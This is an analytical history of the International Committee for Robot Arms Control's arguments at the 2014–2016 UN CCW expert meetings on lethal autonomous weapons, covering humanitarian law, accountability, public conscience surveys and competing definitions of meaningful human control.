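# The International Committee for Robot Arms Control at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2014–2016

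## How did autonomous weapons come before the UN, and what was ICRAC's place in the talks?

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is an association of academics that seeks a ban on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Between 2014 and 2016, diplomats met three times at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss these weapons, which the UN calls "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and campaigners call "killer robots". The meetings took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. ICRAC made statements there as a non-governmental organisation (NGO), and the chairs invited several of its members to speak as experts.

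### The treaty and the laws of war

The CCW is a framework treaty. The convention contains general provisions, and five protocols ban or restrict particular weapons: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, landmines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons wanted a sixth protocol. By mid-2016 the treaty had 123 member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council (Wareham 2016, *Report on Activities*). Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the NGO coalition that ICRAC co-founded, and her accounts of the three meetings are the fullest available. They record in detail who spoke and when, but she judged the direction of the talks as a campaigner for a ban.

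CCW members decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. In 1996 they could agree only on weak limits for landmines, and in 2006 they failed to deal with cluster munitions. Wareham recounts that both times a dissatisfied government started separate negotiations. Canada's produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, and Norway's produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008.

Campaigners preferred to point to 1995, when CCW states adopted a protocol banning blinding lasers before any army had used them in war. Human Rights Watch (2014) called the protocol a pertinent precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons. It is a precedent for acting early, but it covers a fairly distinct device with one characteristic injury. The comparison is loose in that autonomy is a way of controlling a weapon, and engineers can add it by degrees to many existing ones.

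The CCW rests on international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a body unconnected with ICRAC, noted in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015). Three of its rules ran through the whole debate:

- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the military ones.
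- **Proportionality.** Attackers must not go ahead if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precaution.** Those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians, and must call the attack off if the target proves to be civilian or the harm would be excessive.

Two other provisions came up constantly. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would break international law, and several governments thought these national reviews were the right way to handle autonomy. The Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific treaty rule applies. Lawyers disagree about how much it can forbid on its own.

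### ICRAC before the talks

Noel Sharkey, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded ICRAC in September 2009. New Scientist described the four as a robotics expert, a physicist, a bioethicist and a philosopher. In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), they called for an urgent international discussion of arms control for military robots, including whether to prohibit the development, deployment and use of armed autonomous systems, arguing that machines should not make the decision to kill people. Their agenda was wider than the one states later took up, as it also included limits on remotely controlled drones and bans on robotic space weapons and on putting nuclear weapons on unmanned systems.

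A year later, a workshop in Berlin produced a firmer statement. Its 21 named endorsers held that an arms control regime "should prohibit" autonomous robot weapons, with exceptions where automation in weapons was long customary or where there was a compelling case for it to protect lives from immediate threats. The workshop adopted the statement by majority vote, and ICRAC recorded that participants had disagreed about ethics and strategy as well as wording. The endorsers included Sharkey, Asaro, Lucy Suchman, Wendell Wallach and Marcel Dickow, who all later addressed CCW meetings as invited experts.

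By 2014 ICRAC's membership had grown but was still mostly academic. Altmann told the first CCW meeting that members worked in fields from robotics and physics to psychology and international law, and that over 80 per cent held doctoral or Juris Doctor degrees (Sauer, 2014, *ICRAC opening statement to the 2014 UN CCW Expert Meeting*). ICRAC offered its expertise to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which it formed with Human Rights Watch and other NGOs in late 2012. The coalition launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013 under a steering committee of nine organisations (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013, *Consensus*).

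ICRAC's main effort to show wider support was a petition, which Sauer published on its website in *The Scientists' Call* (2012). By October 2013 more than 270 computer scientists, engineers, roboticists and other specialists in 37 countries had signed; Human Rights Watch gives the figure as 272. The signatories made an empirical claim, that there was no clear scientific evidence that robot weapons could identify targets accurately or judge proportionate force, or would be able to in the foreseeable future. They also made a moral claim, that people must not delegate decisions about violent force to machines. Better technology could disprove the empirical claim without refuting the moral one. The petition is a limited measure of opinion, because ICRAC circulated it to find supporters and nobody counted those who declined. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2015), ICRAC asked the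 computer scientist Stuart Russell in April 2015 where the artificial intelligence community stood, and he replied that it was still in the process of taking a position.

### Christof Heyns and the call for a pause

Christof Heyns, a South African jurist, brought the issue of autonomous weapons to governments as the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. His predecessor had asked in 2010 for an expert group on robotic weapons. Heyns (2013) went further in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, which he completed in April and presented to the Council on 30 May 2013.

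Heyns defined "lethal autonomous robotics" as robotic weapon systems that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention". He distinguished automatic systems, which work in structured, predictable settings, from autonomous ones, which can operate in open and changing environments and so may act unpredictably. He also doubted that a human supervisor with a veto would always make a difference. If a machine decides in nanoseconds, using data that the supervisor cannot in practice inspect, he considered the human to be in effect out of the loop and the weapon to be autonomous.

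Heyns treated compliance with humanitarian law as an open question. Robots might fail to recognise that a soldier was wounded or surrendering, and proportionality depends on notions such as the "reasonable military commander" that are hard to turn into code. On the other hand, robots do not act from fear or revenge, and they can hold their fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. Heyns concluded that some systems might comply in some settings. For example, a weapon that only returns fire might comply on a traditional battlefield but fail where it had to distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes.

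His other reasons applied however well the machines performed. Governments that risk none of their own soldiers may go to war more readily. It may also be impossible to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing, because a commander is answerable for a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known of it, and few commanders will understand the programming. Heyns listed possible remedies, such as assigning responsibility in advance and recording every lethal operation. His overriding objection, as he called it, was that it may be inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, including enemy soldiers. If so, he argued, no technical competence could justify deploying the weapons, even if they saved lives overall.

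Heyns proposed that each state declare a national moratorium on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of these weapons until there was an agreed international framework. He also proposed that the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights convene a high-level panel of specialists in law, robotics, military operations, ethics and other fields, to report within a year. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013), by Article 36, a British NGO in the campaign, described the moratorium as one on development. Heyns's list is narrower, since it starts at testing and leaves out research.

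Heyns drew more on the published work of ICRAC's members than on ICRAC itself. He mentioned the organisation once, in a footnote, as a body formed to promote a ban. But he cited Asaro in seven notes, Sharkey in three and Sparrow in two, and he also cited Heather Roff, who was speaking for ICRAC a year later. He credited Asaro with the argument that humanitarian law implicitly requires a human decision to kill, so that any death without one is arbitrary. He also relied on writers who opposed a ban, including the roboticist Ronald Arkin and the lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman. Sharkey may also have had direct contact with Heyns. REF's *Shaping international policy and stimulating international public debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a case study for Britain's national assessment of university research, credits Sharkey with briefings and reports to the UN Special Rapporteur.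 Universities write such case studies to demonstrate their influence, so this is weaker evidence than the footnotes.

Heyns's position hardened over the next three years. After speaking as an invited expert at the first CCW meeting, he reported in Arms Control Today's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate* that there had been much interest in the idea that humans must keep "meaningful human control over each attack", which the NGO Article 36 had named. He said that the concept needed further development. In February 2016 he and another special rapporteur recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that require no such control, and he repeated the call for a ban at the third CCW meeting that April. A ban went further than the moratorium of 2013, but it might cover fewer weapons, because a system that picks its own targets within limits a commander understands and has set might still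 be under meaningful human control.

### From the Human Rights Council to the CCW

Twenty states replied to Heyns in the Council on 30 May 2013. Six of them (Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States) wanted the CCW to take up the matter, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014). They wanted different results. Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban, while the United States told the first CCW meeting that it was premature to discuss one. The CCW could suit both countries because it included the main military powers and worked by consensus, which gave each of them a veto.

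Heyns had written about policing and targeted killing as well as war, and human rights law applies to all three. The move took the discussion to a treaty based on the law of armed conflict, a less natural place to raise these wider concerns. At the first meeting, both ICRAC and Brazil pressed states not to leave human rights aside.

France did the most to bring about the change of forum. In October 2013 its disarmament ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, proposed at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that "an appropriate disarmament forum" discuss the weapons, and sixteen states there supported using the CCW. That month ICRAC (2013) noted that no international process yet existed and said it expected France to propose one. Simon-Michel was also due to chair the CCW's annual meeting in November. On 15 November the members agreed by consensus that he would convene a four-day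 informal meeting of experts in May 2014 on "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". He would then report on it under his own responsibility. The mandate did not mention a ban, a moratorium or negotiations.

Two days after that first meeting closed, Sharkey (2014) announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* that the first part of ICRAC's founding aim was complete. The founders had asked for a discussion between governments. It is harder to establish how far they caused it, because Heyns, Human Rights Watch and the French foreign ministry were also pushing for one by 2013.

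### How the meetings worked

An informal meeting of experts could discuss but not negotiate. It opened with a general debate, in which states spoke first, then UN bodies and the Red Cross committee, and NGOs last. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts*, a record kept by another member of the campaign, lists ICRAC around thirty-ninth among the opening speakers. Sessions on technology, law, ethics and security followed. Diplomats whom the chair had picked as "friends of the chair" presided over most of them. Invited speakers gave short talks, and then states and NGOs asked questions or made statements. At the end the chair wrote a non-binding summary in a personal capacity. States did not allow the meeting to agree recommendations until 2016.

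ICRAC's members could speak at the talks in two ways. They could deliver an NGO statement for ICRAC, which chose the speaker, settled the text and could ask for whatever it wanted, including a treaty. The chair could also invite them to give expert presentations, which helped to frame the session's discussion and were followed by questions from diplomats. Sharkey's presentation was a debate with Arkin on the merits of the weapons.

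| Meeting | Chair | States | Invited experts | ICRAC members among them | ICRAC's statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–16 May 2014 | Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, France | 87 | 18 | Noel Sharkey, Peter Asaro | Jürgen Altmann (opening); Heather Roff (legal session) |
| 13–17 April 2015 | Michael Biontino, Germany | 90 | 30 | Heather Roff | Mark Gubrud (opening); Guglielmo Tamburrini (overarching issues); Matthew Bolton (closing) |
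| 11–15 April 2016 | Michael Biontino, Germany | 94 | 34 | Denise Garcia, Heather Roff, Lucy Suchman | General statement on 12 April, listed under ICRAC's name only |

The attendance figures are Wareham's, and other counts differ slightly. She gives both 86 and 87 states for 2014, and Arms Control Today's *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (2015) gives 88 for the second meeting. The entry for experts in 2015 may be incomplete. Of the twelve people on ICRAC's delegation list, only Roff spoke as an expert in the first five of that year's eight sessions, but Gubrud (2015), in *ICRAC opening statement to the 2015 UN CCW Expert Meeting*, thanked the chair for inviting "our members", in the plural.

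All 18 experts in 2014 were men, which Human Rights Watch called the one glaring exception to a successful meeting. In 2015, 10 of the 30 experts were women, and in 2016, 12 of the 34 were. Roff, who had spoken from the floor for ICRAC in 2014, was one of the experts in both 2015 and 2016.

ICRAC members who spoke at the talks as experts did not necessarily represent it. In 2014, Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts* listed Asaro under ICRAC but Sharkey, ICRAC's chair, under the University of Sheffield. The official programme for 2016, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA 2016), gave only academic affiliations for Garcia, Roff and Suchman. Their presentations are evidence of their own views, and ICRAC's collective position has to come from the statements it made in its own name.

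## Why did ICRAC say autonomous weapons could not be relied on to obey the law?

In Geneva, ICRAC's speakers developed the technical and moral arguments from its petition. They argued that machines could not tell civilians from fighters, weigh civilian deaths against military gain, or behave predictably enough for a commander to answer for them. They also argued that killing a person requires a human moral judgement, a case Peter Asaro made most fully.

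### Arkin and Sharkey

On 13 May 2014, the first day of the first meeting, two roboticists debated the merits of the weapons. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology thought robots could in time behave better than soldiers, but Noel Sharkey, ICRAC's chair, thought nobody could count on that. According to Wareham, they had been arguing about this since at least 2010. Both had given their reasons in more detail in papers for a meeting that the Red Cross committee (ICRC) held in March 2014.

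Arkin began with the record of human soldiers, who had continued to commit atrocities through 150 years of humanitarian law. He traced these to causes such as revenge for losses, unclear orders, poor training and pleasure in killing. Like Heyns, he pointed out that a robot without fear can hold its fire because it need not protect itself. It also need not ignore information that contradicts its expectations, as he believed the crew of the USS Vincennes had done, leading them to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He argued that if robots obeyed the law better than soldiers did, fewer civilians would die, and armies might have a moral duty to use them.

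His laboratory had tested only a prototype in simulation, and he expected success "not soon and not easily", in narrow situations where robots worked alongside soldiers. He therefore supported a moratorium until the weapons could meet international standards, but thought a ban premature and probably unenforceable.

Sharkey replied that decades of research had produced no reliable way for a machine to distinguish lawful targets. Automatic target recognition worked on military objects against plain backgrounds, such as tanks in a desert or ships at sea, but became unreliable in cluttered surroundings. Recognising a civilian or a wounded soldier was much harder, and methods for deciding whether a target was legitimate were "not even in the pipeline yet". He also said that there was no metric for proportionality. Software might help to limit the damage from a strike, but military advantage can't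 be expressed as a number and weighed against deaths, so an experienced commander has to judge. Finally, the enemy would soon learn how the weapon chose its targets and trick it into hitting the wrong ones, and engineers cannot test a weapon for circumstances that nobody has anticipated.

Arkin and Sharkey agreed that the machines of 2014 were not ready, but Arkin compared robots with frightened or vengeful soldiers, while Sharkey compared them with a person and a computer working together, with the person in charge of targeting. Sharkey's comparison is better for several of Arkin's examples, because a remotely operated robot is just as expendable as an autonomous one and can carry the same sensors. Autonomy adds speed and the ability to keep fighting when communications fail.

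Sharkey's claim did not cover defensive systems such as Phalanx, which shoots down incoming missiles, because he did not count them as fully autonomous. They repeat a few set actions in a predictable environment under constant human supervision, and he allowed that they might be acceptable against military objects.

### Who would answer for an unlawful attack?

Heather Roff took up responsibility in ICRAC's legal statement on 15 May 2014. Sauer (2014), in *ICRAC statement on legal issues to the 2014 UN CCW Expert Meeting*, published her text. She set out three conditions under which a commander is criminally liable for what subordinates do:

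1. The commander is their superior and has effective control over them, which courts measure by the ability to prevent or punish their acts.
2. The commander knows of their crimes, or should know.
3. The commander fails to prevent the crimes, or to punish them afterwards.

Roff first pointed out that this doctrine connects commanders to people, not to weapons. If lawyers tried to treat the weapon as a subordinate, the first condition would fail. She held that effective control over a system that learns is impossible, and asked what punishing a weapon could mean. Finally, she argued more generally that the behaviour of autonomous systems is "by definition, stochastic or probabilistic", so it is unpredictable and nobody can have effective control over it.

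The last step in Roff's argument needs more support. Artillery shells scatter and guided missiles sometimes miss, but commanders control them well enough for the law because they know roughly how large the error is and can aim far enough from civilians to allow for it. Australia raised this problem that day when it asked about command responsibility for a guided weapon that unexpectedly misses. Autonomous weapons also need not behave randomly, since one could follow fixed rules exactly and still surprise its user in a complicated place. Christof Heyns had given a better reason in his March paper, where he wrote that computers do not act randomly but that nobody can foresee every interaction between the system and its surroundings. An artillery officer is unsure where a shell will land, but the user of an autonomous weapon may also be unsure what it will aim at. If the weapon goes on learning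 after its tests, those tests are a poor guide to its errors. Roff's argument is therefore strong for weapons that learn in the field or operate in places unlike those where engineers tested them, but weak for other autonomous weapons.

Roff also answered Marco Sassòli, a Geneva law professor who had listed among the advantages of robots that they do not rape. She called this "politically myopic and insensitive", because rape in war has often been an instrument of state policy. This is a good reply to anyone who blames war crimes on soldiers' emotions, since a government that orders atrocities can also order machines to commit them. But it does not answer Sassòli's narrower point about soldiers who disobey orders by committing crimes.

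Thilo Marauhn, a law professor at Giessen, tried to avoid the difficulty over subordinates by placing responsibility at the launch of the attack. A commander would then answer for his own decision to use the weapon, and the programmer or civilian supervisor would be accountable too. David Akerson replied for ICRAC. Wareham summarised his reply as a rebuttal, but in the text that ICRAC (2014) published, Akerson began by agreeing that the law could establish accountability for the launch. He objected that an autonomous weapon makes further decisions after the last human one. The fact that humans had written the program did not solve this, he argued, because the program is part of the system, and they could not predict what it would do even if it worked as designed. He added that software was increasingly writing software. He concluded by asking whether control and responsibility were gradually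 passing from humans to machines.

Control may pass in this way without responsibility passing with it. A commander who releases an unpredictable weapon near civilians can be blamed for releasing it. Heyns described a harder case, in which a commander uses an approved weapon within its limits and it kills unlawfully. The commander will say that he relied on the experts who approved it, and each programmer will have written only part of the software. States and manufacturers might have to pay compensation, but that is different from convicting a person. Peter Lee of the University of Portsmouth told the same March meeting that the crew's moral responsibility would not disappear but would be added to that of everyone above them. Heyns's objection to such arrangements was that if everyone is responsible, no one is. The gap he and ICRAC feared is therefore mainly in individual criminal liability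 for authorised use.

### The lawyers who opposed a ban

All three lawyers on the first legal panel in 2014 thought that existing law could govern autonomous weapons. Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy said that the weapons were not inherently illegal and that armies could use any weapon unlawfully. Matthew Waxman of Columbia University called a ban unnecessary and inappropriate. He argued that banning the weapons in advance could do moral harm if they would make fewer mistakes than soldiers. He also denied that complying with humanitarian law inherently requires human judgement.

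Sassòli had made the most detailed case, in his paper for the March meeting. He assumed that people can keep the machine under control and always predict what it will do, and that engineers may one day build a robot that distinguishes targets as well as the average soldier. He argued that targeting law calls for an objective assessment of facts, not subjective judgement, and that states should try to agree on a formula for proportionality that both people and machines could use. On this view, the lack of a metric that Sharkey pointed out is a fault in present practice that lawyers could fix. But nobody had such a formula, and Sassòli admitted that modelling the infinite variety of situations might prove impossible.

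Sassòli conceded more about military advantage. The value of destroying a bridge changes with the commander's plans and the course of the fighting, so a machine would need constant updates. He called this the most serious humanitarian-law argument against weapons that stay fully autonomous for long periods. Human Rights Watch (2014) made a related point, that proportionality is decided at the time of the attack, not when the commander deploys the robot. Sassòli was also closer to Roff than the debate suggested, because his first assumption was that people cannot remain responsible for a weapon if they cannot predict what it will do. He and Roff disagreed mostly about what engineers could build.

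Wareham recorded that in 2015 William Boothby, a retired British air commodore, and Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor, both rejected a ban and a moratorium and wanted states to rely on national weapons reviews. Sharkey had already objected that reviewers could not guarantee that a weapon was lawful if its behaviour in unforeseen conditions could not be tested. China asked why states had needed the Chemical Weapons Convention if reviews were enough. Human Rights Watch (2015) pointed out that Boothby had also opposed the campaign to ban cluster munitions. States do sometimes adopt bans against military lawyers' advice, but that does not show that the advice was wrong in law.

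Several governments answered ICRAC by suggesting limits on how the weapons were used. In 2014 Israel said that a human could limit a weapon's territory, targets and tasks, and could program it to wait for instructions when the situation was unclear. Britain said that a system might be lawful where no civilians were present, with a high level of human oversight. Sharkey's own example of tanks in the desert supports their argument. Roff replied that no space is really unoccupied, and Human Rights Watch said that armies would be tempted to use the weapons beyond such limits once they had them. ICRAC's technical evidence was enough to justify strict limits on where the weapons could operate, but a complete ban needed either these predictions, which are more about armies than machines, or the moral argument.

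### Was expert opinion converging?

By the second meeting, ICRAC was claiming that the technical question was close to settled. In *ICRAC statement on Overarching issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting*, Tamburrini (2015) said that distinguished experts in computer science, artificial intelligence and robotics agreed that no weapon based on current or foreseeable technology could meet the requirements of distinction, proportionality and precaution as well as an experienced human commander. He added that nobody could realistically estimate when, or whether, engineers would overcome the obstacles.

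Some governments expressed similar doubts that week. Britain listed ten questions that its staff ask before approving a target, and said that a robot able to answer them was beyond even the technology envisaged for the future. Germany did not expect the weapons to be technically capable of complying with the law, and Norway found it difficult to see how they could. But France said it was too early to tell, Sweden declined to make a general statement on lawfulness, and Israel said that prudent use might even promote compliance.

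The lawyers' dissent does not refute Tamburrini, who was speaking of technical experts. Arkin's is harder to dismiss, because he was a prominent roboticist and had told both 2014 meetings that robots might eventually do better than soldiers. Tamburrini's standard, an experienced commander, was also higher than the average soldier Sassòli had in mind.

Sharkey made a similar claim in a text published by the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2018), where he reported that three expert meetings in 2014 had reached a consensus that machines would not be able to apply the principle of distinction in the foreseeable future. The report of one of those meetings, held by the Red Cross committee in March, described software for such judgements as unlikely in the foreseeable future. But it also warned that its key points did "not necessarily reflect a convergence of views", and it recorded diverse opinions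 on where visual recognition might lead. Experts largely agreed about the machines that existed at the time, and ICRAC presented that agreement as if it also covered future machines.

The forecast for the "foreseeable future" gave no date. Machine vision has improved greatly since, and by 2025 Ukrainian forces were using drones that could follow a target and strike it after jamming had cut the radio link. An operator typically picks the target first, so the drones' success is evidence of good tracking, but it does not show that a machine can recognise a soldier who is surrendering or judge whether a target is worth the civilian deaths. Whether weapons that choose their own targets can lawfully be used near civilians is still in dispute.

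### Killing as a moral judgement

Asaro's presentation on 14 May 2014 depended less on that forecast. He told the meeting that the laws of war rest on recognising the people about to be killed as fellow humans, and that a machine cannot consider the value of a life. He argued in his March paper that although the law permits soldiers to kill almost any enemy combatant, it does not follow that they should kill a particular one, for instance when they can achieve their objective without doing so. Someone has to look at the situation from conflicting points of view, weigh things that have no common measure, and take responsibility for the choice. A program can at best approximate the choices that people would make. This reasoning was the basis for the view Heyns had cited, that killing without a human decision is arbitrary, and Asaro thought such killing could be arbitrary even if it was lawful.

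ICRAC (2014) argued in its closing statement that, "most fundamentally", people must not delegate decisions about violent force to machines. ICRAC included nonlethal force used to coerce people in this.

Asaro based the legal requirement for a human decision on the duty to take precautions, which he thought obliges a commander to reason morally about each attack. Nash (2014), in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*, similarly argued that human commanders must judge individual attacks case by case. Sassòli agreed that the law binds only humans, but thought they could decide far from the attack, and well before it, by setting the limits within which the robot fires. The 1977 protocol addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which fits either reading.

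Better technology could weaken part of Asaro's argument. He wrote that programs would not reason morally "at least for the foreseeable future", and then that algorithms could never do it. If the first statement is right, a later machine might reason morally. His claim about dignity does not depend on how good the machines are. He argued that handing over decisions on life and death to them lowers the value of human life in general, as slavery and torture do.

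Canada raised a serious objection to that claim too in 2015, when it asked about the dignity of the people whose lives autonomous weapons might save. Asaro partly answered it in his March paper, where he argued that supporters must show that the weapons would probably save lives, not just that they could. He also doubted that the weapons that spread around the world would be ones that spared civilians. But that answer is empirical, and if the weapons did save many civilians, a defender of Asaro's view would have to say that some people should die so that a human makes each decision to kill. Heyns had accepted that consequence in 2013, and Arkin thought it indefensible.

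### The Martens Clause and the surveys

ICRAC and its allies relied on the Martens Clause, which appeals to public conscience, to turn a moral objection into law. Speakers at the talks read the clause in three ways. Waxman and the United States gave it the least force, holding that it adds no requirements of its own. The United States said it merely confirms that customary principles still apply, and warned that if it did more, the law would change whenever public opinion did. Heyns gave it more force and said autonomous weapons were exactly the kind of case it was designed for. In Wareham's paraphrase, Russia, which did not support a ban, said in 2015 that the clause was part of customary law and a "very significant barrier" to limiting the weapons' development. This wording leaves it unclear whether Russia meant a barrier to the weapons or to limits on them. Asaro used the clause as a guide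 for making new law. His reading is the easiest to defend, because states may write a treaty for moral reasons whether or not the clause already binds them. Greece, which was uneasy about the weapons, doubted that such a general principle was enough to produce a treaty.

Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist, argued in an article on Good Authority that researchers could and should measure public conscience. She had surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, and 55 per cent opposed them, according to Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*.

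On 16 April 2015 Michael Horowitz, also a political scientist, presented a survey with different results. He attributed the difference to the extra context he had given respondents, and he distinguished public opinion from public conscience. Replying for ICRAC in *ICRAC second statement on Overarching Issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting*, Asaro (2015) accepted the distinction, saying that the moral principles underlying opinions stay the same even when opinions shift. But he rejected Horowitz's explanation for the different results. A survey by the Open Roboethics initiative, a research group, had given respondents more context than Horowitz had and offered them remotely operated weapons as an alternative. Robohub's *Open Roboethics initiative delivers statement to the United Nations CCW* reported that most respondents were reluctant to endorse autonomous weapons.

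That survey had also asked people for their reasons. Opponents most often said it was simply wrong for machines to make life-and-death decisions, while supporters most often said the weapons would save their own country's soldiers. Asaro suggested that Horowitz had mixed this wish to protect troops with people's views of the weapons themselves.

The criticism is reasonable, because a question that presents autonomy as the way to save soldiers leaves out remotely operated weapons, which might also save them. But protecting troops is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous weapons, so a survey that omitted it would mislead in the other direction. Asaro's position had also shifted slightly. In March 2014 he had said that whether most people feel it is wrong to be killed by a machine was an empirical question, and that if they did, their view would be a strong basis for new law. Now he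 asked delegates to consult legal and ethical experts and their own consciences as well as the polls.

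## What did ICRAC mean by human control, and why did it fear losing it?

ICRAC's members wanted people to control every use of force, however good machines became at recognising targets. They set out what an operator must know and do before a single weapon attacks, and argued that nobody could meet these requirements once armies used autonomous weapons in large numbers or against each other.

### One operator and one target

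By 2014 the United States and Britain had said that humans would keep a role in decisions to use lethal force. In *Losing control of our humanity* (2014), Sharkey and Maya Brehm, then a consultant for Article 36, objected that this could mean as little as pressing a button to start an attack, or programming a mission in advance. They proposed a scale of five levels of human control, based on research into how people supervise machines.

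Suppose an operator is watching drone video of men loading long, thin objects onto a truck. The objects might be rifles or, in an example Sharkey used later, muckrakes.

| Level | Who chooses the target | What the operator does about the truck | Sharkey and Brehm's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator | Finds the truck, studies it and its surroundings, and decides whether to attack | Acceptable if she is fully engaged |
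| 2 | The operator, from the program's suggestions | Compares the truck with two other vehicles the program has marked, and may reject all three | Possibly acceptable, on the same condition |
| 3 | The program, with her approval | Sees a box around the truck and presses "approve" or "reject" | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The program, unless she objects | Has a few seconds to stop the attack | Unacceptable |
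| 5 | The program | Nothing | Unacceptable |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. It can occur at level 2, if the program ranks its suggestions and the operator simply takes the top one. At level 3 the box marks the truck as a target before she has examined it, so she is more likely to see rifles. At level 4 she also has a deadline, and if she is still unsure when it passes, the attack goes ahead. Sharkey and Brehm pointed out that this reverses humanitarian law's presumption that people are civilians in cases of doubt.

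In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, a later version of the scale, Sharkey cited an experiment by M. L. Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators with level 3 control were significantly less accurate. This is good evidence of automation bias, but it does not show that level 3 is worse overall, because a program that is usually right might prevent more mistakes than it causes. The objection about doubt at level 4 does not depend on error rates.

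Sharkey's example of a rushed veto was the American Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in Iraq in 2003 (he gives the year as 2004), killing three people. The example also weakens his exception for defensive systems, because Patriot is one and both aircraft had crews.

His conditions for proper control were demanding. The operator must understand the target area at the time of the attack, notice changes, think actively about the target, have time to deliberate and be able to call the attack off quickly. A missile that nobody can recall after launch fails the last condition, even if a person chose its target. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, cited a similar finding by the analyst Paul Scharre that many uncontroversial weapons already in service failed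 one set of minimum standards proposed at the first CCW meeting.

### What control requires

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote a fuller account for delegates to the 2016 meeting. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, started from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding why, is not really in control. They concluded that control over any technology depends on four things:

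- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- Its user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the way the technology works and the place where it will operate.
- A person acts while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible.
- Identifiable people are accountable for what happens.

Roff and Moyes argued that in war a person must exercise this control over each attack, at the tactical level. Ordering a campaign does not give a general this control over every attack in it, and a weapon must not move from one attack to the next without a new human order. They feared that armies would otherwise stretch the legal term "attack" to cover long periods of autonomous fighting over a wide area. But they acknowledged that the law does not specify how long an attack may last or how far apart its targets may be. Their rule will remain uncertain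 in practice until states settle those limits.

Roff and Moyes were also more permissive than Sharkey. They accepted that another system rather than a person might intervene in a very fast process, and that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. Sharkey wanted a person with time to deliberate. ICRAC's members agreed on the principle of human control but had not settled how much was enough.

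Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University, defined autonomous weapons by their lack of human control. The working definition she proposed for the third meeting, in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman 2016), covered weapons in which "the identification and selection of human targets and the initiation of violent force" are under machine control, in ways that preclude deliberative and accountable human intervention. She counted vehicles and buildings with people in them as human targets, but left out defensive systems that respond to unambiguous signals from an uncrewed device. She explained that the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" was there to reject the idea that any oversight, however slight, would be enough.

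Other definitions were much narrower. According to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, an article on the Geneva debates, France counted only mobile, adaptable weapons that had no link of communication or control with the chain of command. Britain meant a machine that could understand a commander's intent. A drone whose operator has three seconds to veto an attack still has a communication link, so it would fall outside the French definition. It would arguably fall within Suchman's, because three seconds is too little time to deliberate. A ban based on France's definition would therefore still allow much of what ICRAC feared.

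### The dispute over "meaningful"

Wareham counted 18 of the 32 states in the opening debate of 2015 as interested in meaningful human control. Interest did not always mean approval. Her list included Switzerland, which the next day called the concept an ethical issue, not a legal one, and said that words such as "meaningful" and "appropriate" had no meaning by themselves. France found the notion "too vague" and thought predictability might be a more useful subject. India said its doubts had deepened since the first meeting. Pakistan was "equally confused", although it supported a ban.

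The United States thought the phrase was ambiguous and that people might read it too narrowly. It preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", which people would exercise when developing, acquiring and using a weapon. Israel likewise said that people would exercise judgement at every stage from research to the decision to deploy, and that the weapons would only do what humans had programmed them to do.

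ICRAC replied that the standard was meant to be normative, not technical, and asked how states could achieve it. Roff and Moyes later wrote that critics who focused on the word "meaningful" missed its purpose, which was to show that governments still had to work out what kind of control was necessary. UNIDIR had already observed that humanitarian law treaties leave other terms undefined, such as "unnecessary suffering".

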